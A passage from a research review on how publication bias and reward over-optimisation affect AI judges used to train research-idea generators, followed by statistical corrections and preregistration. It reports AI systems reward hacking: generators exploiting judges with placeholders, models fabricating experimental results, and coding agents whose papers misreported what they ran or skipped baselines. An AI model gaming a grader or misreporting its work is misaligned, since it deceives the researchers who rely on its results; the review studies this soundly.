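More data helps slowly even when the labels are good. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that the achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, provided optimisation is not the limiting factor. By that rule, going from the 6,000 pairs of Wen and colleagues to the 720,341 of Tong and colleagues would allow only about a quarter more improvement. The rule also assumes that the labels come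 from the true reward, with or without noise.

A judge's accuracy on test pairs doesn't reliably predict how well it will work as a reward. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason before answering consistently beat answer-only models in validation, but the advantage shrinks and often reverses when another model is trained on their scores. *IdeaReward* includes a benchmark of 3,056 preferences between ideas, which is useful for comparing judges, but training a generator against a judge will push the generator toward ideas the judge overrates.

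### When optimisation does no harm

A uniform publication filter is harmless here because, as shown earlier, it doesn't change the ranking of ideas. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the same is true of any constant error in a reward.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses the same fact to detect over-optimisation. It grades the model every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A fixed bias in either judge can't make the gap between their scores grow, so a growing gap suggests that the model is exploiting the training judge. The test would miss a bias that both judges learned from the same papers. In the example, both judges would raise their average prediction from 67% to 77%, and the gap would stay at zero.

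Light optimisation also limits the damage. Keeping the best of seven ideas gives a KL divergence of about 1.1 on the scale that Gao and colleagues use, and keeping the best of 1,000 gives 5.9. But whether a little optimisation helps depends on what the judge gets wrong. In the example with three outputs, keeping the best of four raises true quality, but in the example with two kinds of idea, keeping the better of just two raises the share of kind A to 75% and lowers the true success rate to 15%.

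The other safeguard is to run experiments and train on the results. If only one of ten kind A ideas succeeds, an estimate of 77% is no longer credible. But those ten runs don't show that kind B is better. Someone has to test kind B ideas too, and if the generator has stopped writing them, they have to come from somewhere else.

### Ratings before and after execution

A judge trained on experts' ratings of untested ideas would also copy the experts' mistakes. Si and colleagues measured these mistakes in a study of 43 executed ideas, 19 from human experts and 24 from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts scored the proposals beforehand, and reviewers from a similar group scored the finished projects on the same ten-point scales.

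| Average score | Before execution | After execution |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored 1.2 points higher than the human ideas on effectiveness before execution and 0.7 points lower after. With so few ideas, the final difference isn't statistically significant, but the larger drop for AI ideas is. Si and colleagues call this drop the ideation–execution gap. Harsher reviewers can't fully explain it, because the human ideas kept their effectiveness score. The researchers who carried out the ideas made about three changes to each, but these were to details such as datasets, not to the proposed methods.

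Some reviewers assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Like citation counts, a score based on that assumption doesn't reflect the idea's chance of success. If developers had used such ratings as a reward, the generator would have learned to write more like the AI system, whose ideas did no better than the human ones and possibly worse.

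This shows that a judge could match expert opinion perfectly and still be a bad reward. It doesn't show that publication bias caused the experts' optimism, and the AI system is two years old. Si and colleagues still suggest training reward models on past results, including those in published papers, to avoid having to run every idea.

### Rewards taken from papers

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) turned published papers into rewards without training a separate judge. A language model read each paper and extracted a research goal and ten criteria for a good plan. Qwen3-30B, an open model, then learned to write plans for 6,872 machine-learning goals. A frozen copy of the original Qwen3-30B graded each plan, and the reward was the share of criteria it met, with a penalty for exceeding 750 words.

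For each of 100 goals, three experts compared a plan the model wrote before training with one it wrote after. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and expected it to lead to better results 73% of the time, but they preferred it on feasibility only 36% of the time. Nobody carried out the plans, so the 73% is only a prediction, and experts' predictions about AI ideas proved wrong in the ideation–execution study.

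Goel and colleagues also saw over-optimisation begin. The frozen copy's grades kept rising throughout training, but after about 120 steps they began to diverge from those of Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. Its scores for cost-effectiveness rose while the stronger grader's fell. The researchers therefore used the model from step 100. This is a good example of early stopping, but it protects only against errors that the stronger grader doesn't share.

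The criteria introduce publication bias because they come from accepted papers and partly describe what those papers did. For example, one goal is to find a way to improve the documentation that helps language models use software tools. One criterion requires the method to learn by trial and error, which isn't part of the goal, so a plan that solved the problem differently would lose the point. Experts considered 84% of the criteria at least necessary for a good plan, so most are probably sensible. But criteria drawn from a published success are unlikely to include a warning about an approach that failed in an unpublished experiment.

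Criteria missing from a rubric can matter more than grading errors. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with medical criteria and a strong grader beat its original version on 85.8% of prompts when judges used the criteria, but judges of the same class preferred the original on 78.4% of prompts when they compared answers without them. The model had learned to satisfy the criteria at the expense of qualities they left out, such as being concise and factually precise.

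*Debate as Reward* (2026) describes a system in which a generator is given a research question and rewarded if a judge decides that its idea matches the abstract of an accepted paper on that question. A sound idea that never became a paper because its experiment failed would earn nothing. The generator also learned to exploit the judge. For example, it left placeholders for parts of an idea, and the judge, which could see the abstract, filled them in and gave the idea full marks. The researchers then rewrote the judge's instructions and had several agents deliberate over the verdict.

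### Reviewers that never see the experiment

*CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), an early system that used peer review as the reward, trained one model on reviews from the ICLR conference and another to write papers. The writing model produced three papers from each set of references, the reviewing model scored them, and the writing model was trained to prefer the best of the three to the worst. To save time, *CycleResearcher* let the writing model make up its experimental results. Its papers averaged 5.36 in simulated review, compared with 5.24 for human preprints and 5.69 for accepted papers.

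Weng and colleagues state that the results are fabricated and warn against using language models to write papers. But no idea is executed in their set-up, so the writer can make up a positive result for every one. The experiment with economists showed that reviewers' scores depend partly on results, so a reviewer trained on those scores may well reward the writer for inventing better results.

Running real experiments doesn't solve this if the reviewer sees only the paper. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 117 computer science papers that three coding agents produced in a set-up called ResearchArena. A reviewer model that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45, compared with 5.34 for rejected ICLR papers and 5.59 for accepted ones. Other AI reviewers, which could also inspect the code and logs, gave each agent's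 papers an average score 0.4 to 0.9 points lower than the manuscript-only reviewer did.

The researchers then checked the papers against the files. In 77% of Kimi Code's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 5% of Codex's, the results or settings didn't match what the agent had run. In some of Kimi Code's papers, the agent had never run the baselines. All three agents also tended to compare their methods with older baselines, even when their papers mentioned newer ones. The agents used models from early 2026, and newer models may be more careful. But a reward based only on the manuscript gives an agent no reason to be careful, because an invented result looks the same as a real one.

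A lenient reviewer makes rewards even easier to earn. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built an automated reviewer for their system, The AI Scientist. On papers from 2025, it matched human reviewers in balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected ones. But it accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, while human reviewers in an earlier experiment made that mistake 17% of the time. It made up for this by wrongly rejecting far fewer good papers. Lu and colleagues used the reviewer to compare versions of their system, but a generator trained on its verdicts could earn many rewards for work that people would reject.

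### Rewards taken from experiments

An alternative is to use the experiment's result as the reward. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns written ideas into code and runs hundreds of the resulting experiments in parallel. Its two tasks were to improve a method for teaching a small language model mathematics and to train a small language model faster.

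The feedback worked well for a search that kept the better ideas and generated variations on them. Within ten rounds, the search raised accuracy on the mathematics task from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best result from a class of Stanford students. On the other task, it cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, although the best human solution took 2.1.

With reinforcement learning on the same rewards, the average accuracy of the generator's ideas on the mathematics task rose from 25% to 34%, but the best idea in each round didn't improve. Ideas that failed to run scored zero, and complicated ideas failed more often, so the generator learned to propose simple ones. On the training-speed task, the number of ideas that were versions of the same two tricks rose from 51 of 128 in the first round to 119 by the end.

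This narrowing can't come from publication bias, because the rewards didn't come from papers. A generator trained for a high average reward will tend to favour safe ideas even when the reward is a real result. Execution-based rewards can also be exploited. During development, some ideas let the model see the words it was supposed to predict, so the researchers had to lock down the evaluation.

### Training the next judge

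A judge's mistakes can outlast it if its choices decide what later judges learn from. An agent runs only the ideas that the current judge likes, people or agents write up mostly the successes, and the next judge trains on the old papers together with the new ones. In the running example, suppose the agent tries another 1,000 ideas of kind A, of which 100 work. The next judge's estimate for kind A depends on what gets recorded:

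| Results added to the training data | Successes | Failures | Estimate for kind A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 18 | 77% |
| 60% of successes, 2% of failures, as before | 120 | 36 | 77% |
| 60% of successes, no failures | 120 | 18 | 87% |
| Everything | 160 | 918 | 15% |

If the filter stays the same, the loop doubles the evidence for the wrong estimate, which can make later judges more confident in it but doesn't make them more biased. The estimate gets worse only if the filter gets stronger, for example because agents automatically discard every failure.

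Full records would correct the ranking quickly. The estimate for kind B is still 56%, and about 35 fully recorded runs of kind A would normally bring its estimate below that. If the original literature were 100 times larger, it would take about 3,500 runs, unless the judge gave the unfiltered results more weight.

The correction works because the judge's error is optimistic. An agent keeps running the ideas its judge overrates, so failures of those ideas build up in the record and correct the judge. But it rarely runs ideas the judge underrates, so nothing corrects that error. Missing failures make a judge too optimistic about everything, which is the easier error to fix. However, a judge that has learned to reject ideas because earlier researchers implemented them badly may go on rejecting them indefinitely.

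### Chauhan's amplification index

Chauhan tried to estimate how much an automated research system would amplify the bias in a single pass. The estimate starts from the "null result gap", which is the share of published hypotheses that papers present as successful minus the share that are true. For psychology, Chauhan puts the share presented as successful at 92% and the share that are true at 36%, the proportion of studies that succeeded in a large replication project, so the gap is 0.56. The gap is about 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology.

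Chauhan then assigns a multiplier to each stage of the system: 1.4 for retrieving papers, 1.3 for writing about them and 1.2 for automated evaluation. Their product, 2.18, is the "amplification index". Chauhan describes the multipliers as first-order estimates and says that the argument doesn't depend on their exact values, since lower ones still give an index of 1.52 or 1.33. But Chauhan assumes amplification rather than finding it, because the definition requires every multiplier to be at least 1 and the index therefore can't show that a system reduces the bias.

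The individual values have little support either. The direction of the retrieval figure comes from the TESS survey experiments, which concern what researchers publish, not what a search engine finds. The evaluation figure is based on language models' preference for longer answers and for whichever answer comes first, neither of which is a preference for positive results. Zhang and colleagues found that automated reviewers gave credit for honest negative results where human reviewers would not, so the true evaluation multiplier could be below 1 for some systems.

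In a second definition of the index, Chauhan multiplies the product by the gap itself. For psychology, this gives 1.22, which Chauhan interprets as a "saturated regime". But the gap is the share of hypotheses that papers present as successes minus the share that are true, so if 36% are true, it can't exceed 0.64. Multiplying the odds of a reported success would avoid this problem. Odds of 92 to 8, multiplied by 2.18, correspond to 96%, so the gap would grow only from 0.56 to 0.60.

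Treating the replication rate as the share of findings that are real probably makes the gap too large. Published effects tend to be exaggerated, so a replication planned around one may be too small to detect the real effect. If replications detected only 60% of real effects, a replication rate of 36% would mean that about 60% of the original findings were real, ignoring false findings that replicated by chance. The gap for psychology would then be 0.32.

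The null result gap measures false claims in the published record. Despite its name, it doesn't measure missing null results, because both shares refer only to published hypotheses. If a field published all its real successes and none of its failures, the gap would be zero, yet a judge trained on the field's papers would predict that every idea works.

Chauhan doesn't claim that current systems show all these failures. He suggests measuring the multipliers by testing systems on collections of papers with a known share of null results. The qualitative warning is reasonable, particularly the point that AI systems may cite each other's papers as independent evidence when they all rely on the same incomplete literature. But there is no good reason to use 2.18 as an estimate of how much any real system amplifies publication bias.

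## Statistical corrections for results that were never published

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how strongly a literature favours positive results from the pattern of its published results. According to *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025), the first methods for doing this are more than 40 years old. An AI judge would benefit most from an estimate of r, the relative publication probability, because subtracting log r from the judge's log-odds undoes a constant publication filter. But most of these methods need standard errors, which many machine-learning papers don't report. The corrections also have a mixed record when researchers check them against large replications.

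### Selection models

A selection model describes how true effects vary across studies and how the chance of publication depends on a study's result. Hedges worked out an early version in 1984 for the extreme case in which only significant results are published, and Vevea and Hedges published a more general one in 1995. Researchers usually assume that the chance of publication jumps at fixed thresholds, such as a p-value of 0.05, and otherwise doesn't depend on the result. Fitting the model to the effect and standard error from each published study gives a corrected average effect and the size of the jump.

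Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, proved that replications can reveal the jump. Suppose a team repeats every published study with the same sample size and reports every outcome. If publication didn't depend on results, the original and the repeat would be interchangeable, so a significant original with an insignificant repeat would be as common as the reverse. If there are 60 pairs of the first sort and two of the second, significant results must have been 30 times as likely to reach print. With f(a, b) for the frequency of an original result a and a repeat result b, and p for the chance of publication,

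f(b, a) / f(a, b) = p(b) / p(a).

Andrews and Kasy applied this method to 18 economics experiments that another group had replicated, after adjusting for differences in sample size. Insignificant results were 2.9% as likely to appear as significant ones, which makes r about 34. The standard error was 2.7 percentage points, so r could be as low as 12 or far higher than 34. A second version that uses only the original papers gave an r of about 26. In research on minimum wages and employment, significant negative effects were only about three times as likely to appear as insignificant results. Studies of deworming showed no clear selection.

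The economics figure of 34 is much higher than the ratio of three for the TESS survey experiments, partly because it reflects both the authors' decision to publish and the replicators' choice of the most important significant finding in each paper. A judge trained on the headline claims of papers would need a correction for both, while one trained on every row of the results tables would presumably need a smaller correction.

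The method recovers only the ratio between the publication rates of successes and failures. Publishing 60% of successes and 2% of failures leaves the same pattern as publishing 6% and 0.2%, so the method can't show how many results went unpublished. This is harmless here because a judge needs only the ratio. A more serious weakness is that the version without replications assumes small and large studies investigate effects of the same average size. That assumption fails when researchers run a small study because they expect a large effect.

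Once r is known, a developer can also correct individual results. Suppose all significant results are published, but only a tenth of the rest. Andrews and Kasy's formula then shrinks a published effect of 2.2 standard errors to about 1.1 and one of 3 to 2.8, and barely changes one of 5. A developer could train a judge on the corrected gains instead of the published ones, so that it learned less from barely significant ones. In the economics experiments, the correction raised the number of 95% intervals that included zero from two of 18 to 12.

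### Funnel plots, p-curves and z-curves

A funnel plot uses the same input as a selection model and shows each study's effect against its standard error. Without selection, the points scatter evenly around the average, and more widely where the standard errors are larger. A significance filter removes points from one side of the wide end. To be significant, an effect has to reach about 0.2 if its standard error is 0.1, and about 1.0 if its standard error is 0.5. Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025) explains that published effects therefore tend to grow with their standard errors.

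The trim-and-fill method assumes that a funnel plot of all the studies would be symmetrical, and stands in for the missing ones by adding mirror images of the points that have no counterpart on the other side. PET, a regression method, fits a straight line to effect size against standard error and takes the line's value at a standard error of zero, as if from a study of unlimited size. PEESE does the same with the squared standard error. The equivalent for an AI judge would be to supply each training result's standard error as an extra input and set that input to zero when scoring a new idea.

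Andrews and Kasy accept the slope of such a line as a test for bias, although it misses some forms of selection. They warn against treating the line's value at zero as the corrected effect, because selection makes the relationship curved and a straight line no longer fits it. Small studies can also have larger effects for reasons unrelated to publication bias, such as closer supervision of the treatment, and the regression would wrongly remove that difference.

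A p-curve uses only significant p-values, so it works even if no nonsignificant results are published. If none of the effects are real, these p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, and half of them fall below 0.025. If every study has 80% power, 89% fall below 0.025. Both figures assume that all significant results are equally likely to be published and that nobody adjusted an analysis until it passed the threshold. A p-curve can suggest that a set of published findings contains real effects, but as Replication Index notes, it doesn't test for publication bias. It also can't show how many nonsignificant results are missing.

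A z-curve uses the z-values from a set of studies to estimate what percentage of them would replicate. *How Can I Study from Below, that which Is Above?* (Sotola, 2023) compared such estimates with the results of large-scale replications. The estimate applies to the whole set and doesn't identify which studies are unreliable. If it were 50%, a developer could lower every "success" label in the set from 1 to 0.5, which would make the judge less confident without changing how it ranked ideas within the set.

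These methods can disagree about the same data. Ego depletion is the idea that using self-control leaves less of it for later. In the literature on this effect, PET suggests an effect close to zero, while a selection model estimates 0.33 standard deviations. Documentation on CRAN, the main software archive for the statistics language R, says there is no consensus on which adjustment is right for these data.

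### Checks against large replications

In a multi-laboratory replication, many teams follow one preregistered plan and report the result whatever it is. *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects* (Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson, 2020) covers 15 topics in psychology that had both such a replication and a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. The meta-analysis gave a significantly larger effect than the replication on 12 topics, and the pooled effects were almost three times as large on average. Trim-and-fill and a selection model barely changed the pooled effects. PET-PEESE, which combines the two regressions, did lower them, but it also missed more real effects.

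Kvarven and colleagues concluded that statistics alone may not be enough to solve the problem. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, replied that this assumes publication bias caused the whole gap between meta-analyses and replications. For 13 of the topics, they tested a worst case by discarding every significant result in the expected direction and averaging the rest. The mean effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17, but on eight topics the meta-analysis still gave a larger effect than the replication. Some of the gap may therefore come from real differences, such as original researchers adapting their materials to the people they were studying. However, the worst case assumes that publication depends only on whether a result is significant and in the expected direction. If researchers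 also held back their smallest insignificant effects, even this average would be too high.

Lewis and colleagues also found that topics with larger published effects tended to have larger effects in the replications, with a correlation of 0.72. The best-fitting line was

replicated effect = 0.80 × published effect − 0.18,

so a published effect of 0.5 predicts a replicated effect of 0.22. Fifteen topics are too few to fix those numbers, but the approach seems promising for AI judges. A developer could run an unselected sample of ideas and fit the judge's scores to the results, without having to work out why the scores were too high.

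Newer methods do somewhat better on the same 15 topics. *Robust Bayesian meta‐analysis* (Bartoš, Maier and colleagues, 2022) combined selection models with regression on standard errors, giving more weight to whichever fits the data better. According to the researchers' own blog summary, Bayesian Spectacles' *Preprint*, one version had the lowest bias of the methods they compared. A variant of Andrews and Kasy's method exaggerated the effects least, but it produced an answer on only five topics.

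In the newest comparison, *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) assumed a value of r based on evidence from many meta-analyses, rather than estimating it from the studies being corrected. They then gave published null results r times the usual weight. They tested this on simulated data and on two large replications of research with infants. In the first replication, infants preferred the way adults speak to babies by 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.67 in the earlier literature. In the second, 49% of infants preferred a helpful character to an unhelpful one, while earlier studies had suggested that about two thirds do.

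The correction reduced overprediction and made the forecast ranges more reliable, and Li and colleagues recommend it as the default. But in the study of helpful characters, none of the methods produced 95% ranges that contained 95% of the laboratories' results. Li and colleagues suspect that unmeasured differences between laboratories caused this.

### Weighting the training data

Weighting by the inverse of the chance of publication is simple to apply to a judge. Training divides each example's loss, −log P(y | g, A, B), by the chance that such a result gets published. A result with a 2% chance of publication then counts 50 times, once for itself and 49 times for similar results that were never published.

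The papers on kind A in the earlier example contain 60 successes, published at a rate of 60%, and 18 failures, published at a rate of 2%. Weighting turns these into 60 / 0.6 = 100 successes and 18 / 0.02 = 900 failures, so the judge learns the true success rate of 10%. The answer depends heavily on the assumed rate for failures:

| Assumed publication rate for failures | Failures after weighting | Estimated success rate |
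|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,800 | 5% |
| 2% (correct) | 900 | 10% |
| 5% | 360 | 22% |

If no failures were published, weighting cannot recover them, because zero divided by any rate is still zero. The judge would be trained on 100 successes and no failures, and would learn that kind A always works. Li and colleagues also require that at least some null results have a chance of being published. Learning from positive and unlabelled examples avoids that requirement, but it has the problems described earlier.

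For a single kind of idea, weighting gives the same answer as subtracting log r, here log 30, from the log-odds. Weighting is more convenient if r differs between kinds, because each example can have its own weight. But it also makes the data noisier. If 18 of the 78 papers count 50 times each, the 78 carry about as much information as 22 equally weighted papers, and a success wrongly recorded as a failure would add 50 failures to the total.

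The method also requires published failures to resemble unpublished ones. Lewis and colleagues say this explicitly when they explain that it treats published null results as a random sample of all null results. In machine learning, published failures may be mostly those of famous methods, since few readers are interested in the failure of an obscure one. Counting each of them 50 times would train a judge to rate famous methods lower and teach it little about the ideas that people dropped without publishing.

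When a judge is trained on idea pairs, only the pairs in which the paper's proposed method lost need extra weight. In the earlier example of the proposed-method shortcut, the proposed method won 90% of published comparisons, and a win was 21 times as likely to be published as a loss. Counting each loss 21 times turns 90 wins and 10 losses into 90 wins and 210 losses, which gives the true win rate of 30%. To apply this weighting, a developer would have to record which method each paper proposed.

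Since nobody knows r for machine learning, a developer could train several judges with values such as 1, 3, 10 and 30 and check which choices between ideas stay the same. The developer should also try different values for different kinds of idea, because using the same r for every kind can't reverse how two kinds rank. The worst-case check that Lewis and colleagues used doesn't work with win-or-lose labels, since a judge trained only on losses would predict that everything fails. The check needs the size and standard error of each result.

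### Missing standard errors in machine learning

Many machine-learning papers report a single score for each method and no standard error, which rules out selection models, funnel plots, p-curves and z-curves in their usual forms. For some benchmarks, a reader can estimate part of the error. For example, a score of 80% on 1,000 independent questions has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. This estimate includes chance variation in the choice of questions but leaves out variation between training runs. To compare two methods on the same test, the reader also needs their answers to each question, because both methods probably fail on many of the same hard ones.

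The threshold also differs, because machine-learning papers mainly need to beat a baseline. The chance of publication is therefore more likely to jump at a gain of zero than at a z-value of 1.96. Andrews and Kasy show that a jump in the distribution of published z-values reveals a jump in the chance of publication. The same reasoning should work for raw score gaps if their distribution would be smooth without selective publication. If 300 papers reported beating the best baseline by up to half a point and 20 reported losing by up to half a point, then r, the chance of publishing a win relative to a loss, would be about 15 for results near zero.

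Such a count would be easy to make and needs no standard errors. However, authors who keep tuning a method until it succeeds would produce the same jump. The estimate would then combine unpublished failures with failures that were tuned into successes, which need a different correction. The count also would not measure how often large failures go unpublished.

### Replication results as labels

Another way to correct a judge is to replace the published label with the result of a replication. The largest set of such labels in the social and behavioural sciences comes from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 865 researchers studied claims from 3,900 papers. About half of their replications succeeded, and the median effect, measured as a correlation,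 fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

SCORE replicated only positive results, so its labels can identify false positives but can't supply the failures that nobody published. Suppose half of the 60 published successes of kind A were false positives and replication relabelled them as failures. The success rate in the training data would fall from 77% to 38%, but the true rate would be only 5%. The judge would still need weighting or a similar correction for missing studies.

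Failed replications are imperfect labels too. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, the SCORE paper on replication, applied 13 definitions of success and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Its replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effect, but a study with that much power to detect a correlation of 0.25 has only about 45% power if the true correlation is 0.10. Some of the failures therefore probably reflect real but small effects.

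Small changes in method can also change the size of the measured effect. Lewis and colleagues describe a study of how people learn categories, where the effect was 1.49 standard deviations in the original experiment and 0.17 in the first replication. It rose to 0.71 after the replicators removed a handful of minor differences between their design and the original. A judge trained on the first replication alone would have learned that the idea barely worked.

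Language models may make it less work to check published results. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) used them to reanalyse the data from 180 studies. This tests reproducibility, or whether the same data give the same answer, whereas replication needs new data. The Center for Open Science reports that the measures of credibility in SCORE were only weakly related, so one can't substitute for another. In machine learning, rerunning a paper's code could expose a wrong number in a table but wouldn't fix a badly tuned baseline.

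### Predicting which findings will replicate

Replications are expensive, so researchers have tried to predict their results. In two SCORE projects, groups of people were right about 76% and 78% of the time by the best measure for each. The programme's three automated systems did much worse. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems failed to tell replicable claims from the others. An artificial market described on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, predicted that all 30 of its test claims would replicate.

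Newer systems are better. The Center for Open Science launched a public competition in 2025 and scored entries by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. None of the ten teams beat that in the first round, but all 15 did in the second, when they could also train on the first round's outcomes. The center says automated prediction must consistently score below 0.20 before it is a viable way to evaluate research.

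In the third round, eight of 15 teams beat 0.25, according to the Center for Open Science. Of the claims that the models rated in the top fifth, 61% replicated, compared with 29% of those in the bottom fifth. The models were overconfident about the claims they rated highest, perhaps because the overall replication rate was 46%, down from 55% in the second round. The test also had only 41 claims and came from a different replication project. These comparisons use each team's best model in each round, which makes teams that entered several models look better.

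Predictions this good could help a developer decide which published successes to give less weight, but they aren't reliable enough to replace the labels. They also come from models tested on social and health research, where replications mostly fail for different reasons than they do in machine learning.

### The case for filtering by significance

Requiring significance before accepting a finding has some justification. Almudevar and Almudevar argue that science should balance false positives against false negatives rather than focus only on false positives. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which a quarter are true, with 90% power. At the usual 5% threshold, they get 225 true findings and about 38 false ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% would leave about 167 true findings and four false ones, removing 34 errors but also losing 58 real discoveries.

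Almudevar and Almudevar also reanalysed the 2015 psychology project in which 36% of findings replicated. The project had estimated the average power of its replications at 92%, but Almudevar and Almudevar put it at about 53%, because the original effect sizes used to plan the replications were too large. They calculate that if a quarter of the hypotheses about main effects were true, 46% of the significant main effects should have replicated, and 47% did. They chose the figure of a quarter to match another project, which makes the agreement less impressive.

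Andrews and Kasy take a compatible view of publication. Their corrections are meant to help readers interpret whatever gets published, and they don't recommend that journals change their standards to match. Selective publication can save human readers time, but that is a weak reason to keep null results from an AI judge, which can easily train on a million of them.

The trade-off between the two kinds of error also applies to the correction. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of working and the true r is 6. If a developer assumes an r of 30, the corrected judge gives the idea a 17% chance, while an assumed r of 3 gives 67%. An agent that runs only ideas with at least an even chance would reject the idea at 17% and run it at 67%. As explained earlier, experiments correct a judge that is too optimistic but rarely one that is too pessimistic, so when experiments are cheap, it is safer to correct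 too little than too much.

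## Recording outcomes before they are filtered

Statistical corrections depend on a guess about how many failures went unpublished. Researchers can replace the guess with a count if they record each study before anyone knows its result, and research agents can do this with almost no extra work. But an agent's log covers only the ideas it ran, and a judge may have picked those. To learn how the other ideas would have turned out, the agent has to run a random sample of the ones the judge rejected.

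### Registering a study in advance

Researchers preregister a study by posting their hypotheses, design and analysis plan on a public site that stamps the date, before they carry out the study. Their paper later reports any departures from the plan. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) proposes questions for a preregistration form in natural language processing. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) points out that people use the word "preregistration" for both unreviewed plans and peer-reviewed ones. Registered reports are the reviewed kind, with a promise to publish whatever the study finds. A trial registry is a public list of clinical trials, where researchers are meant to register a trial before its results come in.

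A registered report removes the filter on results, which is why the positive rate in psychology's registered reports was so much lower than in its standard papers. A registry entry preserves the description of an idea even if nobody publishes the result. In the running example, researchers tried 1,000 ideas of kind A and published 60 successes and 18 failures. If they had registered all 1,000, a developer would know that 922 results were missing and that the true success rate was between 6% and 98%. That range is too wide to be useful, but the developer could now draw 50 of the missing studies at random and ask the researchers what happened. If two of the 50 had worked, the estimate would be about 97 successes in 1,000, close to the true 100.

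Preregistration could also help with weak baselines. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests that researchers state in advance which hyperparameter values they will search or which tuning method they will use. If the plan also named the benchmarks and required as much tuning for the baseline as for the new method, it would remove much of the freedom that leads to misleading wins.

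### Workshops and open laboratories

Machine-learning researchers tried registered reports at two workshops of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, after a small trial in computer vision in 2019. Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020), in *The pre-registration experiment*, argued that the field rewards only positive results, so groups unknowingly repeat each other's failures. At the workshops, authors submitted a paper without results, and reviewers judged its arguments and experimental design. According to *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, the site of the 2021 workshop, authors heard back in October and had until the following spring to submit their results. A second review was meant to check that they had made a good-faith attempt at the experiments they had promised.

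PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* lists 23 papers with results. In 2021, reviewers accepted ten proposals, but dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021, Virtual* lists only three papers with results. The other seven teams may have published elsewhere, run out of time or lost interest after a disappointing first result. If disappointment was the reason, results were still being filtered between acceptance and completion. Unlike with an ordinary file drawer, though, anyone can see which seven are missing.

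A proposal format also can't prevent authors from running an unreported pilot and submitting only the ideas that succeed in it. Selection by reviewers is less of a problem because they see only the description, and selecting on the description alone doesn't change the success rate for that description, as derived earlier.

Registration did not become standard. In 2025, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams wrote that AI venues still don't require it, and that a mandate would need the agreement of publishers and reviewers. They cite a survey in which researchers recommended preregistration overall but said it could increase stress and lengthen projects.

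Other workshops collect failures after the fact. The best known is "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", whose second edition, listed in dblp's *2nd ICBINB 2021*, was held on the same day as the 2021 preregistration workshop. These papers give a judge some failures to learn from, but they don't represent other failures well, because the authors knew the result when they decided to write and presumably chose failures that would interest other people.

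Marin, an open laboratory that trains language models, records its work as it happens. Marin says that it records all its experiments as issues on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and documents its mistakes. It also registers predictions. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that the loss of a model with 129 billion parameters, a measure of how badly it predicts text, came within 1% of the preregistered value. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a public prediction for a newer model with 535 billion parameters, made before training was due to end on December 1.

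Those predictions test whether a recipe scales as expected, not whether a new idea beats an old one. Marin's smaller experiments are closer to the training data a judge needs. For example, one entry in Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* concludes that a penalty called z-loss can stop a model's internal scores from exploding late in training. That list is curated by hand and covers only experiments with a run or a report, so the full set of GitHub issues would make better training data. But even the full set covers only what one team, with ten full-time staff in September 2026, thought worth trying.

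### Lee's three classes of failure

A record of failures is more useful if it includes the reason each attempt failed. Lee proposes three classes of failure. Type A covers faulty methods, such as a sample too small to detect the effect. Type B covers sound experiments with a null result, and type C covers cases that could be either.

For a judge's training labels, type B counts as a real failure, while type A provides little evidence about the idea. Type C is harder to label because a bad score may come from poor tuning or a hidden bug. Lee calls the scheme preliminary and notes that nobody knows whether people can apply it consistently.

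Lee also outlines two experiments on language models and runs neither. The first would take 200 to 500 completed trials from the registry ClinicalTrials.gov, show models only what was known when each trial began, and ask for the probability of success. Lee expects models to give probabilities that are too high to trials that failed. The second, described earlier, would give models different records of related trials before they answer:

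| Condition | Records in the model's context |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | Successful trials |
| C | Failed trials |
| D | Both |
| E | Both, with the class of each failure |

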